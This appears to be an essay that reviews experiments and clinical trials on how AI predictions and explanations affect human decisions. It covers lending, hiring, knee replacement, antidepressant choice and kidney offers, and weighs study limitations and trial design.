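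In these experiments the researchers decided who saw an explanation, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see one. They acted as loan officers for a private US lender issuing real $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part and that the borrowers came in pairs. The AI gave one borrower in each pair a default risk below 10% and the other a risk above 90%. According to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), participants could accept the AI's recommendation to approve only one loan, or override it and approve both. They received a predicted risk and a recommendation, plus a feature-based explanation if they asked for one.

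*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants who had the choice opted to see the risk scores, but only about 45% opted to see an explanation. Participants who earned a larger bonus if borrowers repaid were more likely than the others to look at the predictions and more likely to avoid the explanations, particularly after learning that the explanations might involve race or gender. In one version, the difference in avoidance was about 10 percentage points. It almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced race and gender, so these participants apparently weren't just trying to save time.

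Chan also found that participants who learned that the AI had penalised a non-White or female borrower were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Someone paid by results might find an expected profit more comfortable to read than a feature-based explanation, because it gives an amount for each borrower without showing what lowered it.

A second experiment by Chan tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them combine a prediction with what they already know. The AI labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now had good reason to distrust the label if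 the gap had caused it, but the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through this reasoning.

A lender who knows something reassuring about an applicant has to make the same connection when the display shows an expected loss of $150. Chan's result suggests that many lenders won't think to ask whether that fact raised the model's estimate of the loss, even when they can get the answer for a small price.

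### Predictions in hiring

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), a field study, followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired workers who left sooner.

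Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or error, not only because they knew something it had missed. This resembles how the loan specialists gave too much weight to their own reading. But managers saw only a colour for each candidate, which is a coarse prediction, and none saw an expected length of stay in months, so the study can't show which form works better. It also didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how long workers stayed.

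Schoeffer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on an earlier step in recruitment. Companies that search for candidates online often have to infer a person's occupation from a short biography. The researchers asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, while the other two saw words that had influenced the model, either job-relevant words such as "research" or gender-associated words such as "husband" and "she". Neither the recommendations nor these feature-based explanations predicted how a candidate would perform or what would follow from contacting them.

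The AI was right about eight of the 14 biographies, or 57.1%. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. These differences weren't statistically significant.

The explanations did affect who was mislabelled, though measuring accuracy alone would not show this. Without explanations, participants labelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Explanations based on gendered words halved this difference to 9.7 points, because participants overrode more recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, whether right or wrong. Explanations based on job-related words widened it. Participants who thought the AI's procedure least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest overrode 31%, but the first group was no better at identifying the errors.

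*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) found in a lending experiment that the opposite can happen. The researchers deliberately trained a model to be biased against women. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time. The 350 participants saw these predictions, which are coarse estimates of risk, and some also saw how much each feature had influenced them. None saw the expected result of lending or refusing.

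When the features included gender, the explanations helped participants notice that the model was unfair. Yet participants who saw them accepted fewer women than those who didn't, and about as many men. The same happened when the model used the applicant's university, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender, except that the explanations didn't help people notice the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people justify an unfair prediction to themselves. Accuracy also rose, but the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data were more often late, which meant that following the model's bias would have improved participants' scores. When the researchers then told participants about the bias, those who also had explanations accepted more women.

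It is hard to predict from these two experiments how people will respond to reasons that involve gender. An expected length of stay, such as "14 months", would contain no such reasons, so a recruiter would have less cause to object to the prediction or to rationalise it. If the model had learned from records in which women left sooner because the firm treated them badly, the recruiter would see only a lower number for women. The results from loan specialists suggest that recruiters might also give such a figure too little weight relative to their own impression of a candidate. We can infer little from those results about whether it would help to add a second figure for the predicted outcome of rejecting the candidate.

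### The missing costs of refusal

That second figure is hard to produce in both fields. In the $10,000 loan example, refusing brings $0, and Dreyfuss and Hoong also set the payoff from refusing to zero in their theory. This baseline doesn't change which option is better, but it can determine whether lending appears as a gain or a loss, as in the earlier savings account example.

Zero may also be the wrong amount to show for refusing, because a lender that refuses one applicant can lend the money to another. In *The Value of Man in AI and Man*, a study of small-business lending, Chen, Cheng and colleagues value a loan that the AI recommended refusing as if the firm had lent the money at the previous month's average interest rate. Suppose an applicant's loan would earn $300 and the average loan of that size earns $500. A display that counts the alternative shows "Lend: +$300. Refuse: +$500",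 and the lender should refuse. If the lender has spare money and nobody else to lend it to, refusing earns nothing and the lender should make the loan. The right figure for refusing depends on the lender's other opportunities, which don't appear in the application.

An employer has the same problem to a greater degree. After rejecting a candidate, it may hire someone else, keep looking or leave the job empty. A prediction of "Reject: 0 months" ignores these alternatives and would make almost anyone look worth hiring. Whether to hire a candidate who will probably stay nine months depends on whether the next-best one would stay six months or 14. The employer also can't easily check these predictions, because it never learns how long the people it rejected would have stayed.

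Even a correct prediction of the lender's or employer's outcome leaves out the effect on the applicant. Take the borrower with a 75% chance of repaying, whose loan would lose the lender $150 on average. Suppose the loan pays for a van that would raise the borrower's earnings by $4,000 if the business succeeds and the borrower repays. If the borrower defaults, fees and a damaged credit record would cost them $6,000. The loan is worth 0.75 × $4,000 − 0.25 × $6,000 = $1,500 to the borrower on average. A lender who reads "Refuse: $0" can't see that refusing would deprive the borrower of this expected gain.

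Adding the $1,500 to the display would require knowing what happens to people after a refusal, which lenders rarely record. It would also raise the question of how much a lender should give up for an applicant's benefit. A bank might accept losing $150 so that an applicant gains $1,500, but it couldn't do this for every applicant and stay in business. The applicant's figure would also sometimes be a reason not to lend. If this borrower's chance of repaying were 55%, they would lose $500 on average by taking the loan.

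Chan's findings suggest that some lenders would use a figure for the applicant's loss, but lenders whose pay depends on results might choose not to see it.

Some harms to applicants can't appear in a display about one person. Participants in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues sometimes labelled a woman professor as a teacher. A recruiter acting on that label might never have told her about a suitable job. Her case alone would not show that this mistake happened to women professors almost twice as often as to men. To find the pattern, an employer would have to compare its mistakes across many candidates, and it would need to know which of the people it passed over were qualified.

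## Whether real choices and results change: trials in medical treatment

Most participants in the lending and vehicle experiments risked no more than a small bonus. Medical researchers have studied real treatment choices by randomly assigning patients or their clinicians to receive individual predictions beforehand. The main trials concern knee replacement and antidepressants. Most of these trials also followed patients' health afterwards, so they can show whether patients got better as well as what was chosen.

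### Knee replacement with a full decision aid

People with severe osteoarthritis of the knee can have the joint replaced or manage the condition with exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections. Between 10% and 20% of those who have the operation are dissatisfied afterwards, so a forecast for the individual patient could help with the choice. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues tested such a forecast with 129 patients at the University of Texas at Austin's medical school in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (2021).

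All the patients read educational material about the disease and its treatments. The 60 in the control group then saw the surgeon as usual. The other 69 first answered questions about their preferences, such as how much surgical risk they would accept, and each received a personal report. The report gave the estimated chances that a knee replacement would noticeably improve the patient's condition, leave it the same or worse, or cause complications. The surgeon also received the report and went through it with the patient.

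In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 201 patients and followed them for longer. The forecasts came from a model trained on data from over 700,000 people who had the operation. Given one patient who improved and one who didn't, the model gave the first a better forecast 77% of the time. The equivalent figure for complications was 72%.

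| | 2021, full aid | 2021, education only | 2025, full aid | 2025, education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision quality (0 to 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 24.8% | 15.0% |
| Knee health at the start (0 to 100) | 38.8 | 35.7 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Knee health at the last follow-up | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

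The last follow-up came after four to six months in the earlier trial and six to nine months in the later one.

In both trials, a higher proportion of patients had the operation if they received the full aid, but each difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11 in each). Roughly pooling the two results gives an increase of about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 19), which suggests that the aid led some patients to have surgery they would otherwise have declined or put off. However, this calculation was not part of either trial's plan, and both trials took place at the same institution, where the surgeons knew which patients had the aid.

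The improvement in decision quality is clearer, but the score comes from five questions about the consultation, such as how much the patient and the clinicians discussed the reasons for and against surgery. Surgeons went through a report on these matters with one group, while the other group had no report. A higher score therefore shows that patients noticed a fuller discussion, which is worth having, but not that they chose the treatment that was better for them.

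Consultations with the aid lasted about two minutes longer in each trial, a difference that could be due to chance. In the later trial, patients who had the aid reported less regret after six to nine months than those without it (18.2 against 27.2 out of 100) and were more likely to get the treatment they had wanted (91% against 76%). Patients with the aid were more satisfied with the consultation in the earlier trial, but not in the later one.

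The result for knee health is harder to explain. In the 2025 trial, patients with the aid scored 22 points higher at the last follow-up, although only a quarter of them had surgery. The extra operations can't account for this, because even if surgery added 50 points to a patient's score, operating on another 10% of patients would raise the group's average by only five. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients became more engaged and kept to their treatment plans better, which is possible but would be a large effect for one report and one consultation. Patients also rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, so some may have answered more favourably. The earlier trial found a relative improvement of only 4.9 points. Two of the investigators, Bozic and Jayakumar, co-developed the aid, though they report no personal financial interest in it.

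The personal report predicted results only for surgery, although many knees improve without it. In the 2025 trial, 37 of the 96 control patients with a final score had improved by a clinically meaningful amount. Only 15 control patients had surgery, so at least 22 improved without it. A patient who reads "70% chance of improvement" and assumes that the knee will otherwise stay the same will overestimate the benefit of surgery.

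The existing model was trained only on data from people who had the operation, so forecasting the outcomes of non-surgical treatment would require different data. Jayakumar and colleagues hope to add these forecasts once clinics have recorded enough results from exercise, physiotherapy and other treatments.

When researchers introduced the same aid at a clinic in San Antonio, staff said the scores helped them prepare for conversations with patients, but that their limited understanding of the algorithm made the scores hard to discuss. Bozic, Tsevat and colleagues, in *Incorporating Patient-Reported Outcomes into Shared Decision Making with Patients with Osteoarthritis*, also found that patients remembered more discussion of non-surgical treatment after the clinic adopted the aid. Before then, patients had noticed that rehabilitation hardly came up. The aid may therefore help partly by giving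 staff and patients a reason to discuss all the options, even though it forecasts the outcome of only one.

*An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid* (Bansback, Trenaman and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned trial that also combined a decision aid for patients with a report for the surgeon. According to Jayakumar and colleagues, this combination improved decision quality mainly by increasing patients' knowledge. Later work by Marshall and others on the same team found no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction or quality of life. The Austin results are harder to explain by increased knowledge, because both groups there received the same educational material.

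### A forecast with little else

*Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* (Zhou, Patten and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a prediction by itself. The researchers recruited 211 people in Australia who were considering a knee replacement, most of them members of a private health insurer. Everyone entered the same kinds of information about themselves on a website. Then 105 of them saw a forecast of how likely they were to improve after surgery, and the other 106 did not. The researchers added no preference exercise or special consultation, and they didn't tell participants that the study was testing a prediction tool.

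The forecast placed each person in one of ten bands, from least to most likely to improve. In the trial's protocol, *Evaluating willingness for surgery using the SMART Choice (Knee) patient prognostic tool*, Zhou, Weeden and colleagues (2022) planned to present the forecast as the results of 100 similar patients. In the protocol's example, 35% of patients in the lowest band improved after surgery, 54% in the fourth and 88% in the highest. Interviews suggested that some participants misread their band. Someone could easily take "4 out of 10" to mean a 40% chance of improving, for instance, which is too pessimistic given the 54% in the example.

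The main outcome was participants' willingness to have surgery if medically fit. After six months, the forecast had made no significant difference. After adjusting for the groups' different starting points, the odds of being willing were 0.85 times as high among people who saw the forecast as among those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.71. Since 53% of the control group were willing, the interval is compatible with the forecast lowering that share to about a third or raising it to about two-thirds, so the trial doesn't show that the forecast had no effect.

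A second question, about which treatment participants wanted, gave a more interesting result.

| Preferred treatment after six months | Saw the forecast | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Knee replacement | 30.5% | 37.7% |
| Non-surgical treatment | 45.7% | 24.5% |
| Not sure | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| No answer | 13.3% | 12.3% |

People who saw the forecast were much less likely to be unsure, and this difference remained significant after adjustment (p = 0.009). The shift towards non-surgical treatment was no longer quite significant after adjustment (p = 0.06). These were among several secondary results, so they are best treated as ideas to test in another trial. But they suggest that a forecast may help undecided people even if it rarely persuades those who have made up their minds.

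The forecast seems to have moved people away from surgery in Australia, while the full aid seems to have moved them towards it in Texas. Both responses could be sensible. The Texas patients had advanced osteoarthritis, but many of the Australians had an earlier form, and few of the Australians were in the top four bands. People with milder symptoms have less to gain from an operation, so we would expect the two groups to move in opposite directions if they were following their forecasts. We can't confirm this from the trials, because they also differed in country, recruitment and the surgeon's part in the discussion.

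Zhou and colleagues also measured willingness to have surgery instead of counting operations, and they note that they didn't examine how well the two correspond. In the control group, which received no forecast, the share of participants willing to have surgery fell from 70% to 53% in six months, perhaps because people join such studies when their symptoms are at their worst.

### Choosing an antidepressant

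Doctors often have to try several antidepressants before one works. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues tested a system meant to shorten that search. It estimates the patient's chance of remission (having few remaining symptoms) with each of eight common antidepressants and two combinations. Clinicians see these percentages listed from highest to lowest. Unlike the knee reports, the list lets them compare predicted outcomes across options. But some treatments, including psychotherapy, appear without a percentage because the developers had too little data.

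The trial, published in 2025, randomly assigned 47 clinicians in Canada and the United States to two groups. Both groups received training in the same treatment guidelines and saw their patients' questionnaire results. One group also had the system, which combined the predictions with step-by-step advice from the guidelines. Funding ran out early, leaving 61 patients for the main analysis. Of the 42 whose clinicians had the system, 12 (28.6%) were in remission when they left the study, compared with none of the 19 in the control group (p = 0.01). Patients whose clinicians had the system also improved faster.

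This result is fragile. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of such control patients to recover, or two out of 19. If two had, the same statistical test would have given a p-value of about 0.19. The test also treats patients as independent of one another, although many shared a clinician. Clinicians also knew whether they had the system when they recruited patients. Those with it recruited 53 patients and those without it recruited 21, so the two groups of patients, and their clinicians' effort, may have differed from the start.

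It is also unclear whether the predictions were responsible. The developers intended them for the first visit, when about two-thirds of the clinicians opened them. Almost none opened them later, but many kept opening the guideline advice, including 68% at the eight-week visit. That advice changes with the patient's progress and covers matters such as dosing, so it could have improved results even if the predictions did not influence the choice of drug.

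The model also tended to rank escitalopram first. If a system gives most patients the same top choice, its individual forecasts add little to a general instruction to start with that drug. The trial's main results compare symptoms, not prescriptions, so they don't show whether the percentages changed what clinicians prescribed. Benrimoh and several co-authors worked for or held shares in Aifred Health, the company that developed the system.

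The PETRUSHKA trial (Cipriani and colleagues, *JAMA*, March 2026) is much larger and shows a clear change in prescriptions. It compared usual care with a web-based tool among 520 eligible adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*, the developers built the tool from the data of 130 trials and the health records of over 25 million patients in England. The tool predicts how well each drug will work and how well the patient will tolerate it. Patients then say which side effects they most want to avoid, such as drowsiness or sexual problems, and the tool adjusts its ranking.

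*Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that patients in usual care most often received sertraline (52%), citalopram (15%) and fluoxetine (9%). With the tool, the most common drugs were mirtazapine (29%), escitalopram (28%) and vortioxetine (24%).

Patients also stayed on these drugs longer. By week eight, 17% had stopped taking the antidepressant they were prescribed, compared with 27% in usual care (p = 0.007). Side effects led 9% to stop with the tool and 16% without it. This is the best evidence in these trials that a system built on predicted outcomes can change both the consultation and what happens afterwards.

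The evidence that patients felt better is weaker. Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at week eight. At week 24, patients in the tool group rated their depression lower, at 7.1 against 9.2 on a 27-point scale, but fewer than half of the patients in each group gave this rating, and they knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug. Assessors who didn't know found no significant difference in symptoms at either point. Patients' knowledge of the tool's role could also have affected the main result, since they might keep taking a drug just because they believe it suits them personally.

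PETRUSHKA also differs from a predicted-outcome explanation. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression Combining Individual Choices* describes PETRUSHKA's output as a ranked list of recommended drugs, which does not tell the patient what to expect from each one. The trial therefore supports recommendations that combine predictions with the patient's own values, but it does not show whether displaying the predictions would help further.

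It also does not show how much of the benefit came from personalisation. The tool made more difference in Brazil and the United Kingdom, where the patients were in primary care, than in Canada, where they were in psychiatric care. Psychiatrists have more experience with a wide range of antidepressants, while non-specialists may tend to prescribe the one or two they know best. Advice to consider others might have helped non-specialists' patients even without an individual ranking.

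### Accepting or declining a kidney

Predicted outcomes are well suited to the choice transplant surgeons face when offered a kidney: accept it, or wait for a better one and risk the patient dying in the meantime. In *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance*, McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues (2023) presented offers to 53 transplant professionals in an online application and varied the information they saw. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so this was not a treatment trial.

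One display, close to a pure predicted-outcome explanation, showed how the patient's risk of death would develop if the surgeon accepted the kidney and if the surgeon declined it. The display made people decide faster but did not change their decisions. Predictions of the patient's risk of death and of the time until a better offer made participants agree with one another more and feel more confident. So did describing the risk of death as a loss instead of a gain. Neither agreement nor confidence shows that the decisions were right, since professionals who see the same mistaken forecast could agree on a poor choice.

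UNOS provides the software in which US transplant programmes view organ offers. Its *Predictive analytics* reports that 15 programmes tried a prediction tool on real offers in 2022 and that their acceptance rate rose from 16.8% to 19.7%. A comparison with similar programmes also favoured the tool. But the programmes were not assigned at random, and UNOS helped develop the tool.

The live tool also shows less than the experimental display. It predicts how long the patient may wait for another offer and how likely they are to survive the next three years without a transplant. Both predictions are about declining the offered kidney, and the tool doesn't show how the patient would be likely to do with it. Describing only the dangers of waiting might raise acceptance whether or not the kidney is good. The Austin reports, by contrast, described surgery but left out the alternative.

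### Isolating the effect of the prediction

Except in the trial by Zhou and colleagues, patients or clinicians who received predictions received other help as well.

| Trial | Predictions covered | Other help that only this group received | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayakumar and colleagues, 2021 | Surgery only | Preference questions and a report to discuss with the surgeon | Surgery 23% against 12% (p = 0.11) |
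| Jayakumar and colleagues, 2025 | Surgery only | The same | Surgery 24.8% against 15.0% (p = 0.11) |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | Surgery only | None | No significant change in willingness |
| Benrimoh and colleagues, 2025 | Ten drug treatments | Step-by-step guideline advice | Not among the main results |
| PETRUSHKA, 2026 | Several drugs, shown as a ranking | Preference questions and shared decision-making | Different drugs prescribed |

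Any of these additions could work without a forecast. Preference questions make patients think about what they want, and a report gives the surgeon a reason to spend the consultation on the choice. Clinicians who know they are testing a new tool may also take more care. Bansback's team gave patients education and individual forecasts together, so either could have produced the gain in knowledge.

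In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledges that his trial can't show whether patients benefited from a better-matched drug or from being asked what they wanted. He says researchers would need a different design, such as a factorial trial, and many more patients to find out.

A factorial trial tests two things at once by giving patients neither, one or both. For knee replacement, everyone could receive the same educational material and a report of the same length. Half of the reports would give the patient's own predicted results with and without surgery, and the other half would give average results for all patients. Separately, half of the patients in each group would answer the preference questions. Surgeons would then have a report to discuss with every patient, so the effect of an individual forecast would no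 longer be mixed with the effect of extra attention.

If 15% of patients have surgery when they see average figures and 25% when they see their own, such a trial would need about 500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 500 would also test the preference questions. More patients would be needed if the personal figures and the preference questions change each other's effect, for instance if a forecast is useful only to patients who have thought about their priorities. Detecting an interaction as large as that 10-point effect takes about four times as many patients, or roughly 2,000.

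Larger trials of complete decision aids won't isolate the effect of the forecast. For example, *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement* (Lange, Deckert and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial in which centres switch from usual care to an individualised aid at different times. This design can show whether the whole aid helps, but the forecast is only one part of it.

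Researchers would also have to decide whether to randomise patients or clinicians. If they randomise patients, a surgeon who has discussed 50 individual forecasts may start to describe the odds differently to patients in the group without forecasts, which would make the forecasts look less useful than they are. Randomising clinicians, as Benrimoh and colleagues did, avoids this. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more patients. Someone other than the clinicians should also recruit them.

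The share of patients who choose surgery is a poor measure of success. Suppose 100 patients have an 85% chance of improving after surgery and another 100 have a 45% chance. Without forecasts, half of each group has surgery, and 65 of the 100 operations succeed. With forecasts, 70 patients from the first group and 30 from the second have surgery, and 73 of the 100 operations succeed. A trial that counted only operations would find no effect, because the total is the same.

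To detect this, a trial would have to calculate a forecast for every patient, including those who never see it, and check whether seeing it affects the choices of people with good prospects differently from those of people with poor prospects. Zhou and colleagues had the data for this comparison, because everyone in their trial entered the same information, but they couldn't complete it because too few participants had a high predicted chance of improvement. Even a clear result would show only that patients follow the forecasts. To learn whether they are right to do so, researchers would have to compare the later health of the randomised groups, using assessors who don't know which patients saw a forecast. Checking the forecasts' accuracy would not be enough, because a forecast that changes treatment can also change how accurate it appears.
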